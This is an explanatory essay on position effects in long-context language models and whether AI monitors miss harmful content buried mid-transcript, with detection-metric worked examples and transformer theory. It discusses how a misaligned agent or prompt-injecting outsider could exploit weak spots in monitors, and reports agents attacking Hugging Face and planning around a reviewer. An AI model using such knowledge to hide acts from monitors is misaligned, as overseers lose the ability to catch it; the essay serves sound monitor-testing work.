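# Harmful content that AI monitors overlook because of where it stands, and what fine print teaches about it

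## How a monitor reads, and two ways to hide text from a reader

An AI monitor is a language model that reads a text, or the record of what an AI agent did, and flags harmful content. Companies and government institutes use monitors because much of this material is now too long for people to read in full. But language models do not use every part of a long text equally well, so someone might be able to hide a harmful passage or act by choosing where it appears. Lawyers, consumer researchers and document reviewers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since a contract clause or a page of a company report can also go unread.

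### Models, agents and transcripts

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, compares the window to a working memory. The developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, images, the results of tools and the model's own output all take up room in it. Anthropic's current models have windows of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so one million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. Even within that limit, Anthropic warns, accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

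An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as running a program, searching the web or editing a file, and choose its next step based on the results. The transcript is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did during a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A monitor with only the transcript has to infer the outcome.

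Agents write a large part of that record themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a simple agent's transcript. The transcript opens with a message about the agent's role and another giving the task, and then messages from the model alternate with tool output. Each message from the model can contain reasoning, commentary and a tool call. The tool output comes from software and may include web pages, emails or files that outsiders wrote.

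Transcripts have grown quickly. The Institute, a British government body, studied 6,390 of them from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Most had 100 to 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. By October 2026, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, were analysing a single run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent had to produce a research paper. The main agent delegated work to sub-agents, which generated 89% of those tokens. Pilditch and colleagues say transcripts grew because models had come close to the top score on short tests, so evaluators moved to open-ended tasks in which agents plan, delegate and act over many steps. Expert reviewers' time does not grow at the same rate.

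A record of thirteen million tokens does not fit into a context window of one million, so someone must split, sample or summarise it before a monitor can read it. Anything left out at that stage never reaches the monitor.

Investigators of serious incidents face the same limit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure it prepared, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

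### What a detection score measures

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain a harmful act. The prevalence, or share of transcripts that are harmful, is 0.1%. The monitor flags 8 of the 10, so its recall is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts, a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A person who reads all 108 flagged transcripts will find only 8 harmful ones. Overall accuracy is of little use at this prevalence, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time but have a recall of zero.

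Low numbers like these occur in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one in 10,000, and many of those came from the company's own deliberate tests. How often problems actually occurred remains unknown, because an act the monitor missed produced no alert. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this is reassuring only about the kinds of problem employees notice.

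Measuring a monitor's recall requires an independent count of what it should have found. For *Catching One in Five* (2026), people read every transcript in a test of a deployed agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch, the model that checked the agent's quality caught 2 of the 9 error patterns that people had identified. In another batch, of 100 rounds, it flagged no failures, while the human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. These were faulty orders rather than harmful acts. The model's scoring guide also covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it may have missed some errors because they fell outside the guide rather than because of how it read.

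Recall can also make a monitor look better than it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. A judge model then received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left that reply unchanged, so the judge had exactly the same input as for the correct run. Its recall on those types was still between 34% and 76%, simply because it flagged the correct runs equally often. Mohammadi's remedy is a subtraction:

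*paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the correct runs from which they came*

The result here was zero. When the same model had to check each step, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 correct runs. It had failed because the evidence was missing from its input, not because of position.

### Position, length, rarity and prominence

A position effect is a change in how well a reader uses or detects content, due only to where that content appears. Three other properties of a text are easy to confuse with position. Length is how much text there is. Rarity within a text is how small a share of it the harmful item makes up. Visual prominence is how much the item stands out through size, colour, contrast or spacing.

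Ordinary comparisons change several of these at once. If a sentence moves from a two-page memo into a 200-page report, the text around it becomes a hundred times longer, the sentence's share of the text falls to a hundredth of what it was, and its distance from the beginning and the end usually grows too. A monitor that catches the sentence in the memo and misses it in the report has a weakness, but we can't tell from this comparison which one it is.

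*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of rarity. It tested 15 guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe, on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. When harmless encyclopedia text surrounded a harmful passage, so that the passage became rarer as the input grew, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the harmful passage filled the whole input, so that only the length grew, recall fell from 85% to 67.5%. Rarity therefore accounts for most of the loss. The second test is lenient, since the guardrail has many chances to notice the same passage. Neither average measures the effect of position, because the first pools results from five positions and the repeated passage has no single position.

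The same experiment shows how a pooled score can understate a drop in recall. The guardrails' accuracy on harmless text fell by an average of only 1.3 percentage points, so on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about half as much as recall did.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) does include position. It uses inputs built from randomly chosen sentences and separately varies their length, the share that is harmful, the region of the text where the harmful content appears, and the kind of harm, with 128 random draws for each setting. This control makes the inputs less realistic, because a list of unrelated sentences has none of the structure of a document.

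Small grey print on a white background is hard for a person to notice. According to Anthropic, agents that use a web browser can either extract the text from the page's underlying code or take screenshots, and the better choice depends on the page. A screenshot preserves the print's size and color, but extracting it as plain text removes them, so it is no less prominent than the headline.

### Two ways to hide text

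A writer can hide text from a person while a machine still reads it, in two ways. The text can be invisible on the page while software can still extract it from the file, as has happened in court filings and in papers under peer review. Or it can be fine print that anyone could read but hardly anyone does. In both cases the machine may be working properly, but it reads text that the person doesn't notice.

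Text can also reach the model but have too little influence on its answer. The tokens are in the context window, and a person who turned to the right line would see the words at once, but the model answers as if they were absent or unimportant because of its design and training. When this failure depends on where the text is, it is a position effect inside the model. Invisible text in a court filing is not evidence of such an effect. If the model obeys that text, this is evidence that the model used it.

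The remedies differ too. Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page can expose words that a person cannot see, but it doesn't help a monitor that already has all the words and uses some of them badly.

### Three authors and what each one needs

Text under review may come from an outsider, an AI agent or a company, and these writers want different things from their readers. An outsider typically relies on prompt injection, placing text in material that an AI system reads so that the system will obey it as an instruction. A misaligned agent pursues aims its developers did not intend.

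| Author | Controls | Needs | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | One document among the many that an agent reads | The agent must read the text and act on it before anyone intervenes | The agent may ignore the text; whoever finds it has evidence of intent, and an author with a known name can face penalties |
| Misaligned agent | Its own messages and tool calls, and so much of the transcript's content and length | The reviewer must miss an act | One detection can lead developers to search its other runs, and to restrict or retrain the model |
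| Company drafting a contract | The whole form, including wording, length, order and layout | The customer must accept the term, and the term must hold up afterwards | Customers can sue, and a court can refuse to enforce a term that a reasonable person would not have noticed |

A position effect helps some of these authors and hinders others. An outsider needs the agent to obey a planted instruction, and a model that makes poor use of a passage is also less likely to obey an instruction there. The outsider therefore gains only if the agent uses the passage well and the monitor does not, which can happen when the two are different models or receive the text in different forms. A misaligned agent doesn't need anyone to act on its text, so it needs only a weak spot in the monitor.

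Agents can take such a reader into account. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed a model would check their transcripts for how they had reached their results, and planned accordingly. This is evidence that the agents reasoned about a reviewer, but not that they knew where a reviewer reads poorly.

The company has the most control over its text but is also the easiest to trace. It sends its form to thousands of customers under its own name, and any customer who sues can use the form as evidence. Courts may also refuse to enforce a term that no one notices, so the company cannot simply rely on inattentive readers.

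### When an average hides a weak place

Average recall depends on where the test items stand:

*average recall = the sum, over all positions, of (share of test items at that position × recall at that position)*

The designer of the test sets those shares, often without meaning to. An author with something to hide may distribute text quite differently.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 widely used long-context tests in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* and found none that controlled position, surrounding text and length together for reasoning tasks. In their experiment, they placed a school mathematics problem among worked solutions to other problems, in inputs of about 64,000 tokens. The model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of the text and 8% of those in the middle. If a test had nine-tenths of its items at the end and the rest in the middle, the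 model would score about 87%, which would not reveal how often it failed in the middle.

Solving a problem is a different task from detecting harm, and each condition had only 50 problems. The gap also disappeared when the filler was unrelated prose. Some models showed little of this weakness, and three of four newer ones stayed within 6 percentage points of their end-of-text accuracy in the same test at that length, although all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the filler consisted of unanswered questions. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) also reports sharp differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash found stated facts almost perfectly at every depth of the text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to nearly 50% in the middle on questions that required inference. Most of these models are smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about any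 particular monitor in use today. They do show that a model can score well on average and still do very badly at one place in a text. The question for monitors and human reviewers alike is when an average detection score hides a place where detection fails.

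## Why language models use some parts of a long text less than others

In 2023, researchers documented that language models used one part of a text less than the rest, in texts only a few pages long. The best models of late 2026 score much higher on far longer texts, though developers seldom publish scores for each position in the text. Theorists have traced part of the pattern to the networks' design. Their results show how much each part of a text can influence a model's output, but not whether a monitor notices harm there.

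### The 2023 experiments

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on two tasks in which the needed information could be moved without changing the correct answer. In the first, models answered 2,655 questions from real Google searches, each with its own set of short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage in each set contained the answer, though a search system had ranked the others as relevant. The table shows the share of correct answers with 20 passages, by the position of the passage containing the answer.

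| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 percentage points when the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth, and rose about 9 points when it moved from there to the end, so a plot of accuracy by position forms a U. At its lowest, accuracy was slightly worse than with no passages at all, even though the input contained the answer. The whole input was about 3,000 tokens, or seven to eight pages.

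The other models fit the U less well. Scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points, while LongChat-13B's score dropped once the answer was no longer in first place and barely recovered at later positions. Liu and colleagues also tested three sizes of Llama-2. The two larger models produced a U, but the smallest did better the later the answer came.

Some simpler explanations for the U-shaped curve failed. The curve remained when Liu and colleagues replaced the near-miss passages with random ones, and when they shuffled the passages and told the model that the order was random. GPT-4 did better overall but had the same curve. A longer context window did not help either, since the long-window version of a model performed almost exactly like the ordinary one on inputs that fit both.

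The second task required almost no understanding of language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 did this nearly perfectly at every length. The long-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the longest list (about 15,000 tokens). That rose to 100% when the request came before the list as well as after it. The same change helped little with the questions about Wikipedia passages, so the failures there involved more than looking something up.

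People who memorise a list recall its first and last items best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Liu and colleagues were surprised to find a similar pattern in language models, since their internal mechanism can in principle retrieve any token equally well.

### Long-context scores in 2026

The curve had already changed by 2024. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placing the target at six evenly spaced depths. The models generally did best when the target was near the end, and on long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

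Retrieval scores have since come close to the maximum. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes MRCR v2, a test that puts several identical requests into a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to a particular one. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 100% with eight identical requests in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Between 512,000 and one million tokens, it scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

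OpenAI reports one score for each range of lengths and doesn't break the scores down by position. A score of 100% rules out a weak spot among the positions tested, but a score of 96.3% doesn't quite rule one out. If all the lost points fell on one tenth of the test items, the score on those items would be 63%.

Tasks that require most of the text rather than one passage remain harder. In GraphWalks, a model gets a long list of links between the points of a network and must give the result of an operation on it, such as searching outward from one point. The blog Agentpedia quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model of mid-2026. On the outward search, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Monitoring has something in common with both tests. A single harmful act may sit in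 one place, but the monitor gets only a general description of what to look for, and the harm may become clear only when the monitor connects several steps.

Most scores by position are for models from Chinese developers, and they come from independent researchers. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the developers' main result tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and found none. The developers featured coding and agent tests prominently.

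In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, some models could solve a mathematics problem at the end of a text but not in the middle. Their wrong answers also hint at the cause, because the models had often answered a neighbouring problem instead. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end. When Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 percentage points of their usual end-of-text accuracy at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models they could check were still 10 to 12 points short.

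So the models could solve the problem but didn't reliably pick it out from others like it. The added copy doesn't prove that position was the cause, because it also repeats the problem and makes it more noticeable. Scores sometimes fell even when the filler didn't resemble the problem. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, lost 30 points when the problem was in the middle of unrelated prose at 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nothing at any length tested when the filler was worked solutions, but it lost 22 points at the longest length when the filler was unanswered questions. A developer who had tested only with worked solutions would have concluded that the model had no weak position.

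### How a transformer passes information along

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, only the attention step moves information between positions in the text, while the rest of the layer works on each position separately.

For each position, the attention step computes three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of every position it may use, which gives each of them a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The update is then a weighted sum:

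*update of position i = the sum, over all usable positions j, of (attention weight of j × value of j)*

Developers train these models to predict the next token, so a position must not draw on anything after it. The causal mask prevents this by giving every later position a weight of zero. As a result, the first token is available to every position in the text, and the last token only to itself. The mask may also explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did so much better with the request in front of the identifier list. When the request comes only at the end, the model processes the whole list without any information about which pair it will need.

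A residual connection adds the update to a position's old vector instead of replacing that vector, so part of what was at the position passes directly to the next layer without mixing with anything else.

Positional encoding gives the model information about the order of tokens and the distance between them. One method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance, so nearby text gets more weight. The more common method, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their score depends on the distance between them.

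After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. An earlier passage therefore affects that prediction only through the information from it that reaches this vector.

### What the causal mask does alone

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) analyzes how an untrained transformer weights positions in a text. Its weights are random, so queries and keys are unrelated and the attention scores are all close to zero. Softmax then gives the same weight to every position a token can use, which means its own and all earlier ones. The hundredth token, for example, averages the first hundred tokens.

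Let *x* be a position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and leave out residual connections for now. With one layer, the last position takes an equal share from everywhere, so every *x* has a weight of 1. With two layers, information from *x* first moves to some position *y* between *x* and the end, and from there to the last position. The last position gives every *y* the same weight, and *y* gives *x* a weight of 1/*y*. Adding up 1/*y* over all values from *x* to 1 gives ln(1/*x*), the natural logarithm of 1/*x*. Each further layer adds another round of averaging, and after *H* layers the result is:

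*weight of x = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!*

With two layers, the weights at 5%, 50% and 95% of the way through the text are about 3.00, 0.69 and 0.05, where 1 would be an equal share. Text near the start has more than four times the influence of text in the middle and almost sixty times that of text near the end. Earlier tokens have more influence because their information can reach the last position through more intermediate tokens.

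The mask alone therefore makes influence decline from the start of the text onward instead of forming a U. The decline becomes extreme as layers are added. With 24 layers, the formula gives the midpoint a weight of about 10⁻²⁶, and nearly all the influence belongs to the very beginning.

### How residual connections restore the end

A text of four tokens is short enough to work through by hand. The table shows what share of the last position's final vector comes from each token. In the last row, each layer's new vector is half the old vector and half the output of attention.

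| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, mask only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, mask only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, mask and residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The residual connections give the last token a route that bypasses the averaging. This raises its share from the smallest to the largest, but leaves a trough between the two ends, lowest at the third token, just before the last. Chowdhury's formula for long texts gives the same pattern. The weight falls from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumps at the last.

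The size of the jump depends on how much each layer keeps. If each layer keeps a share *k*, the part of the last token that never mixes with anything is *k* raised to the power of the number of layers. If *k* is one half and there are 24 layers, less than a ten-millionth is left. For a tenth to remain, each layer would have to keep about 91%.

Chowdhury checked the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. Chowdhury measured how strongly the last position's final vector responds to a small change at each input position. Predicted and measured influence ranked the positions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and switching RoPE off made practically no difference. In the trained model, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times as much influence as the least influential, compared with 100 times before training. The most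 influential region also widened, from the final token to roughly the last 10 to 15% of the text.

Training also added an effect that the formula doesn't include. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, influence jumped at the boundaries between excerpts in the trained model but not in the untrained one. A trained model therefore responds to a text's structure as well as to position, and an agent's transcript, with its many separate messages and tool results, is highly structured.

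Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, built a more flexible account for trained models. In their version each layer has its own mixing strength, λ, which is the share that comes from attention:

*layer t = (1 − λ for layer t) × old content + (λ for layer t) × attention*

Multiplying all the layers together gives each token's influence on the last position. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved, under an assumption that their models met almost exactly, that three factors shift this influence. Each layer of causal masking shifts it towards the start of the text. A stronger residual connection (a lower λ) and a positional encoding that favours nearby text both shift it towards the end. The balance between the three determines whether the pattern of influence is U-shaped.

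They tested this on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and on several collections of text, for 30 combinations. For each model they estimated λ from the size of the vectors before and after every attention step. Separately, they measured how much a small change at each position altered the probability of the predicted next token. To turn the predicted profile into the measured one, influence would have to move an average of 9% of the text's length. Without residual connections the figure was 62%, and with a fixed half-and-half mixture it was 60%.

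In a further test, they strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the resulting shift in all 24 comparisons. This is better evidence than a close fit, since a theory could match a set of curves without identifying what produces them.

The two accounts disagree in places, and there is a fair objection to each. Chowdhury points out that a theory using mixing strengths taken from trained models cannot cleanly separate the effects of design from those of training. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of theirs, with equal attention everywhere and one constant mixing strength. They add that the formula yields a single spike at the end, whereas real models have a broad rise.

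They also differ on positional encoding. Chowdhury thinks it is irrelevant to the basic shape and that adjusting it only treats a symptom. The argument is sound for RoPE in an untrained network, because rotating a random vector produces another random vector. It does not apply to ALiBi, which already penalises distance when training begins, or to a trained network, whose queries and keys are no longer random. Herasimchyk and colleagues' account is better supported for trained models, because it covers more models and its predictions held when they changed the attention step.

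### Attention, influence and the answer

Each token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value, and the value can be tiny. The weights alone therefore don't show what a model used, though people often read them that way. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of size 0.01 adds 0.006 to the update, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value of size 2 adds 0.1, about seventeen times as much.

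The best-known case is attention sinks, tokens at the very start of the input that, as *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) explains, absorb a large amount of attention even when their meaning is unimportant. A chart of attention weights would suggest that the model was concentrating on the first word. In the untrained network, every layer attends equally to all usable positions, and influence builds up at the start of the input only over several layers. Chowdhury presents the mask formula as the true origin of attention sinks, but this confuses that gradual buildup of influence with extra attention to the first token within a layer.

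Attention weights still matter. Chowdhury cites 2024 work by Hsieh and colleagues, who estimated the part of models' attention that depended only on position and removed it. The models then made better use of the middle of a long text.

Both theories measure influence, meaning how the output responds to a small change in the input, and not whether the answer is correct. A passage can slightly affect the output probabilities without changing the answer, and a passage with little influence per token can still determine the answer if nothing else in the text is relevant to the question. Chowdhury says explicitly that the measure is not one of retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and task performance to future work.

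In a 2024 study subtitled *When Transformers Know but Don't Tell*, Lu, Gao and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, to identify where in a text the needed information stood. The vectors encoded its location, yet the models often failed to use this in their answers. However, a probe is trained separately from the model, so its success does not show that the model itself could have used what the probe found.

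*Distractor-Aware Truncation* argues that the 2023 results don't justify dropping the middle of a transcript to shorten it for a monitor, although some developers infer that they do. Models have difficulty using text in the middle, but they may still use it, and cutting it removes any answer it contains.

### From influence to a monitor's misses

None of this work establishes that a trained monitor misses harmful content along the same curve. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured next-token prediction in ordinary prose, mainly on texts of 256 tokens, with longer runs of 2,048. A monitor may read several hundred thousand tokens, and its developers may have trained it specifically to flag harm. It may also write out its reasoning before it decides. That could help, since a passage it copies into its reasoning then stands near the end of the text, where the added copies in the mathematics experiment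 helped so much. But three of the four newer models in that experiment reasoned before answering, and all three still lost accuracy in the middle of unanswered questions.

Training can override the position bias that a network's design creates. Claude-1.3 found identifiers at every position in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra retrieved perfectly from texts more than a hundred times as long as the 20 passages that GPT-3.5-Turbo failed on. The smallest Llama-2 model had the same causal mask and residual connections as the larger ones but showed no advantage for information at the start. Chowdhury's description of the middle as "structurally hostile" to retrieval is therefore too strong for trained models in general.

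*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews the measurements and concludes that the shape and severity of the effect vary with the model, the length of the input and the task. It also cites a finding that position matters little in practical search systems, because misleading passages appear in the positions models use most as often as useful ones do. Models built to detect harm also vary. Chen and colleagues found some guardrails that missed more harmful content in the middle than elsewhere, others that stayed effective at every position, and two that caught almost nothing at any position in long inputs.

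These theories are a reason to test a particular monitor at several positions in a text, and they can help testers guess where it might be weak. Testers still need to put the same harmful content in different places and count how often the monitor flags it.

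## Finding harmful sentences in long inputs: a content-moderation experiment

Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran a test of this kind on social media posts in October 2025. They gave language models long lists of sentences, some of them toxic, offensive or hateful, and counted how many of the harmful ones each model found. Their revised paper, *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs* (2026), covers inputs of 600 to 30,000 tokens. The first version's main results stop at 6,000 tokens, with extra runs at 15,000 and 30,000 for two of the three models. The revised version also replaces the third model, LLaMA-3, with LLaMA-3.1. Both versions report the same broad pattern for every factor.

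### How the test works

The three models in the first version were LLaMA-3-8B from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and Mistral-7B from Mistral AI. All are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none had extra training for the task. LLaMA-3 can take in only about 8,000 tokens, so it could not process the longest inputs.

The sentences came from three public datasets, mostly of Twitter posts and Wikipedia comments, which people had already labelled as harmful or harmless.

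| Dataset | Kind of harm | Sentences | Share harmful | Implicit share of the harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JigsawToxic | Toxic comments | 119,675 | 11% | 35% |
| OffensEval | Offensive language | 13,240 | 33% | 34% |
| IHC | Hate speech | 21,480 | 38% | 87% |

The instructions to the models define a toxic sentence as one rude or hostile enough to make others leave a conversation. Hate speech is abuse aimed at a group, or at a person for belonging to it. Explicit harm is clear from the words, as with a slur or an insult, while a reader has to infer implicit harm from what the sentence suggests.

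For each trial, Ghorbanpour and Fraser drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from one dataset, mixed them and numbered them in order. An instruction before the list defined the harm and gave a short example. The model had to return only the numbers of the harmful sentences and leave out any it was unsure about. Comparing its answer with the human labels measures recall on individual sentences, whereas most guardrails give one verdict on a whole text.

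The experiment varied input length, the share of harmful sentences, their position and the type of harm separately, with 128 trials for each setting. Sentences averaged about 30 tokens, so an input of 1,500 tokens held about 50 of them. If a quarter were harmful, the 128 trials together contained about 1,600 harmful sentences, and chance would typically move a recall of 60% by about one percentage point. At 600 tokens and a harmful share of 5%, each input had about one harmful sentence, and chance would typically move the same recall by about four points.

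### The same sentences one at a time

To test whether the models could recognise the harm at all, Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave them each sentence separately and asked for a yes or no. The table shows the first version's figures for recall, then precision, which is the share of flagged sentences that were harmful.

| Sentences | LLaMA-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 98% / 28% | 94% / 47% | 97% / 29% |
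| Offensive | 89% / 43% | 77% / 55% | 84% / 48% |
| Hateful | 89% / 48% | 71% / 59% | 90% / 49% |

LLaMA-3 and Mistral missed few harmful sentences but flagged many harmless ones. Of every 1,000 sentences in the toxic dataset, about 108 are toxic. LLaMA-3 flagged 106 of those, along with about 269 of the 892 harmless sentences, a false-alarm rate of 30%. On hate speech, its false-alarm rate was about 60%. It raised this many false alarms even though it was instructed to answer no when unsure. Qwen2.5 raised about half as many false alarms on hate speech but missed nearly three times as many hateful sentences.

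The models had lower recall on sentences in lists than on the same sentences read singly. Precision could be higher in the lists, at least in inputs of 600 to 1,500 tokens. The models also no longer flagged far too many sentences, and the number they flagged was close to the number that were harmful. Reading a text piece by piece can therefore raise recall, but with considerably more false alarms.

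The two tasks differ in the form of the answer as well as the amount of text, though. One requires a yes or a no and the other a list of numbers, and a small model may be more likely to answer yes than to add a number to a list. Some of the loss in recall could come from this difference.

A model can also flag roughly the right number of sentences and still get many of them wrong. Suppose a list of 200 sentences contains 50 harmful ones and the model flags 50, 30 of them correctly. It has missed 20 harmful sentences and flagged 20 harmless ones, but the total is still right, so counting the flags would not reveal the errors. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list gives a model enough information to estimate roughly how much of it is harmful, but not enough to identify the harmful sentences.

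### Why detection seemed best at a quarter

The best overall score came when about a quarter of the input was harmful. That score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the harmful and the harmless sentences. It starts from F1, a single number that is high only when both precision and recall are high:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Macro-F1 is the average of two such numbers, one for finding harmful sentences and one for finding harmless ones. In the first version, it rose as the harmful share went from 5% to 25%, then levelled off or fell at 50%. The fall was clearest in longer inputs and on the toxic dataset. Ghorbanpour and Fraser take this as a sign that models have an implicit expectation of how common harmful content is.

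There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the peak. Imagine a monitor that always finds 60% of harmful sentences and always flags 10% of harmless ones, whatever the mixture. Its scores would be these:

| Harmful share | Recall | Precision | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 24% | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 60% | 67% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
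| 50% | 60% | 86% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

This monitor makes no assumption about how many sentences are harmful and classifies each kind equally well in every row, yet its macro-F1 peaks when a quarter of the sentences are harmful. When harmful sentences are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. When they are common, misses make up a large share of the sentences labeled harmless. The first version reports the same effect in a real model. LLaMA-3's precision on single toxic sentences rose from 28% to 76% when the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, while its recall stayed at 98%.

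The models' recall is more informative, because changing the share of harmful sentences does not automatically change it. In the lists, recall kept rising as the harmful share increased to one half. The models were therefore more likely to find a given harmful sentence when there were many others, and most likely to miss it when harm was rare, which is the usual situation for a monitor.

The comparison with single sentences also depends on how rare harmful content is. When 5 or 10% of the sentences were harmful, LLaMA-3's macro-F1 on hateful and offensive material was slightly higher for lists than for sentences read one at a time. When a quarter or more were harmful, it was higher for sentences read one at a time. The model flags too many sentences when it reads them singly, which lowers its score most when nearly all of them are harmless.

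### Longer inputs and more harmless sentences

Recall fell as inputs grew. Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured this in two ways.

In one comparison they lengthened the whole input but kept the harmful share the same, so the answer got longer too. With a quarter of the sentences harmful, a complete answer has about 5 numbers for an input of 600 tokens, about 50 for 6,000 tokens and about 250 for 30,000. A small model may lose its place in such a long answer or end it early, and every number it leaves out counts as a miss. A monitor that gives a single verdict doesn't have this problem, so its recall might fall less with length, or fall for other reasons.

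In the other comparison, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences at between 10 and 100, so the correct answer stayed the same length, and added harmless ones until the list had up to 200 sentences. Recall fell in all three models. Precision fell in LLaMA-3 but stayed about the same in Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Mistral was slightly steadier as the list grew, while Qwen2.5 had better recall in short lists. Every added sentence made the input longer as well as the harm rarer, so this isn't an entirely clean test of dilution (the effect of surrounding harmful content with harmless content), although they describe it as one.

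Chen and colleagues separated the two in their guardrail experiment and attribute most of the loss to rarity. They also tested far smaller shares than Ghorbanpour and Fraser, whose lowest is 1%. One harmful command in a long agent transcript can make up much less of the text than that. On average, the guardrails caught 74% of harmful passages that made up at least half of a user's message, but 32% of those that made up less than 0.5%. For harmful passages in a model's replies, recall fell from 84% to 34%.

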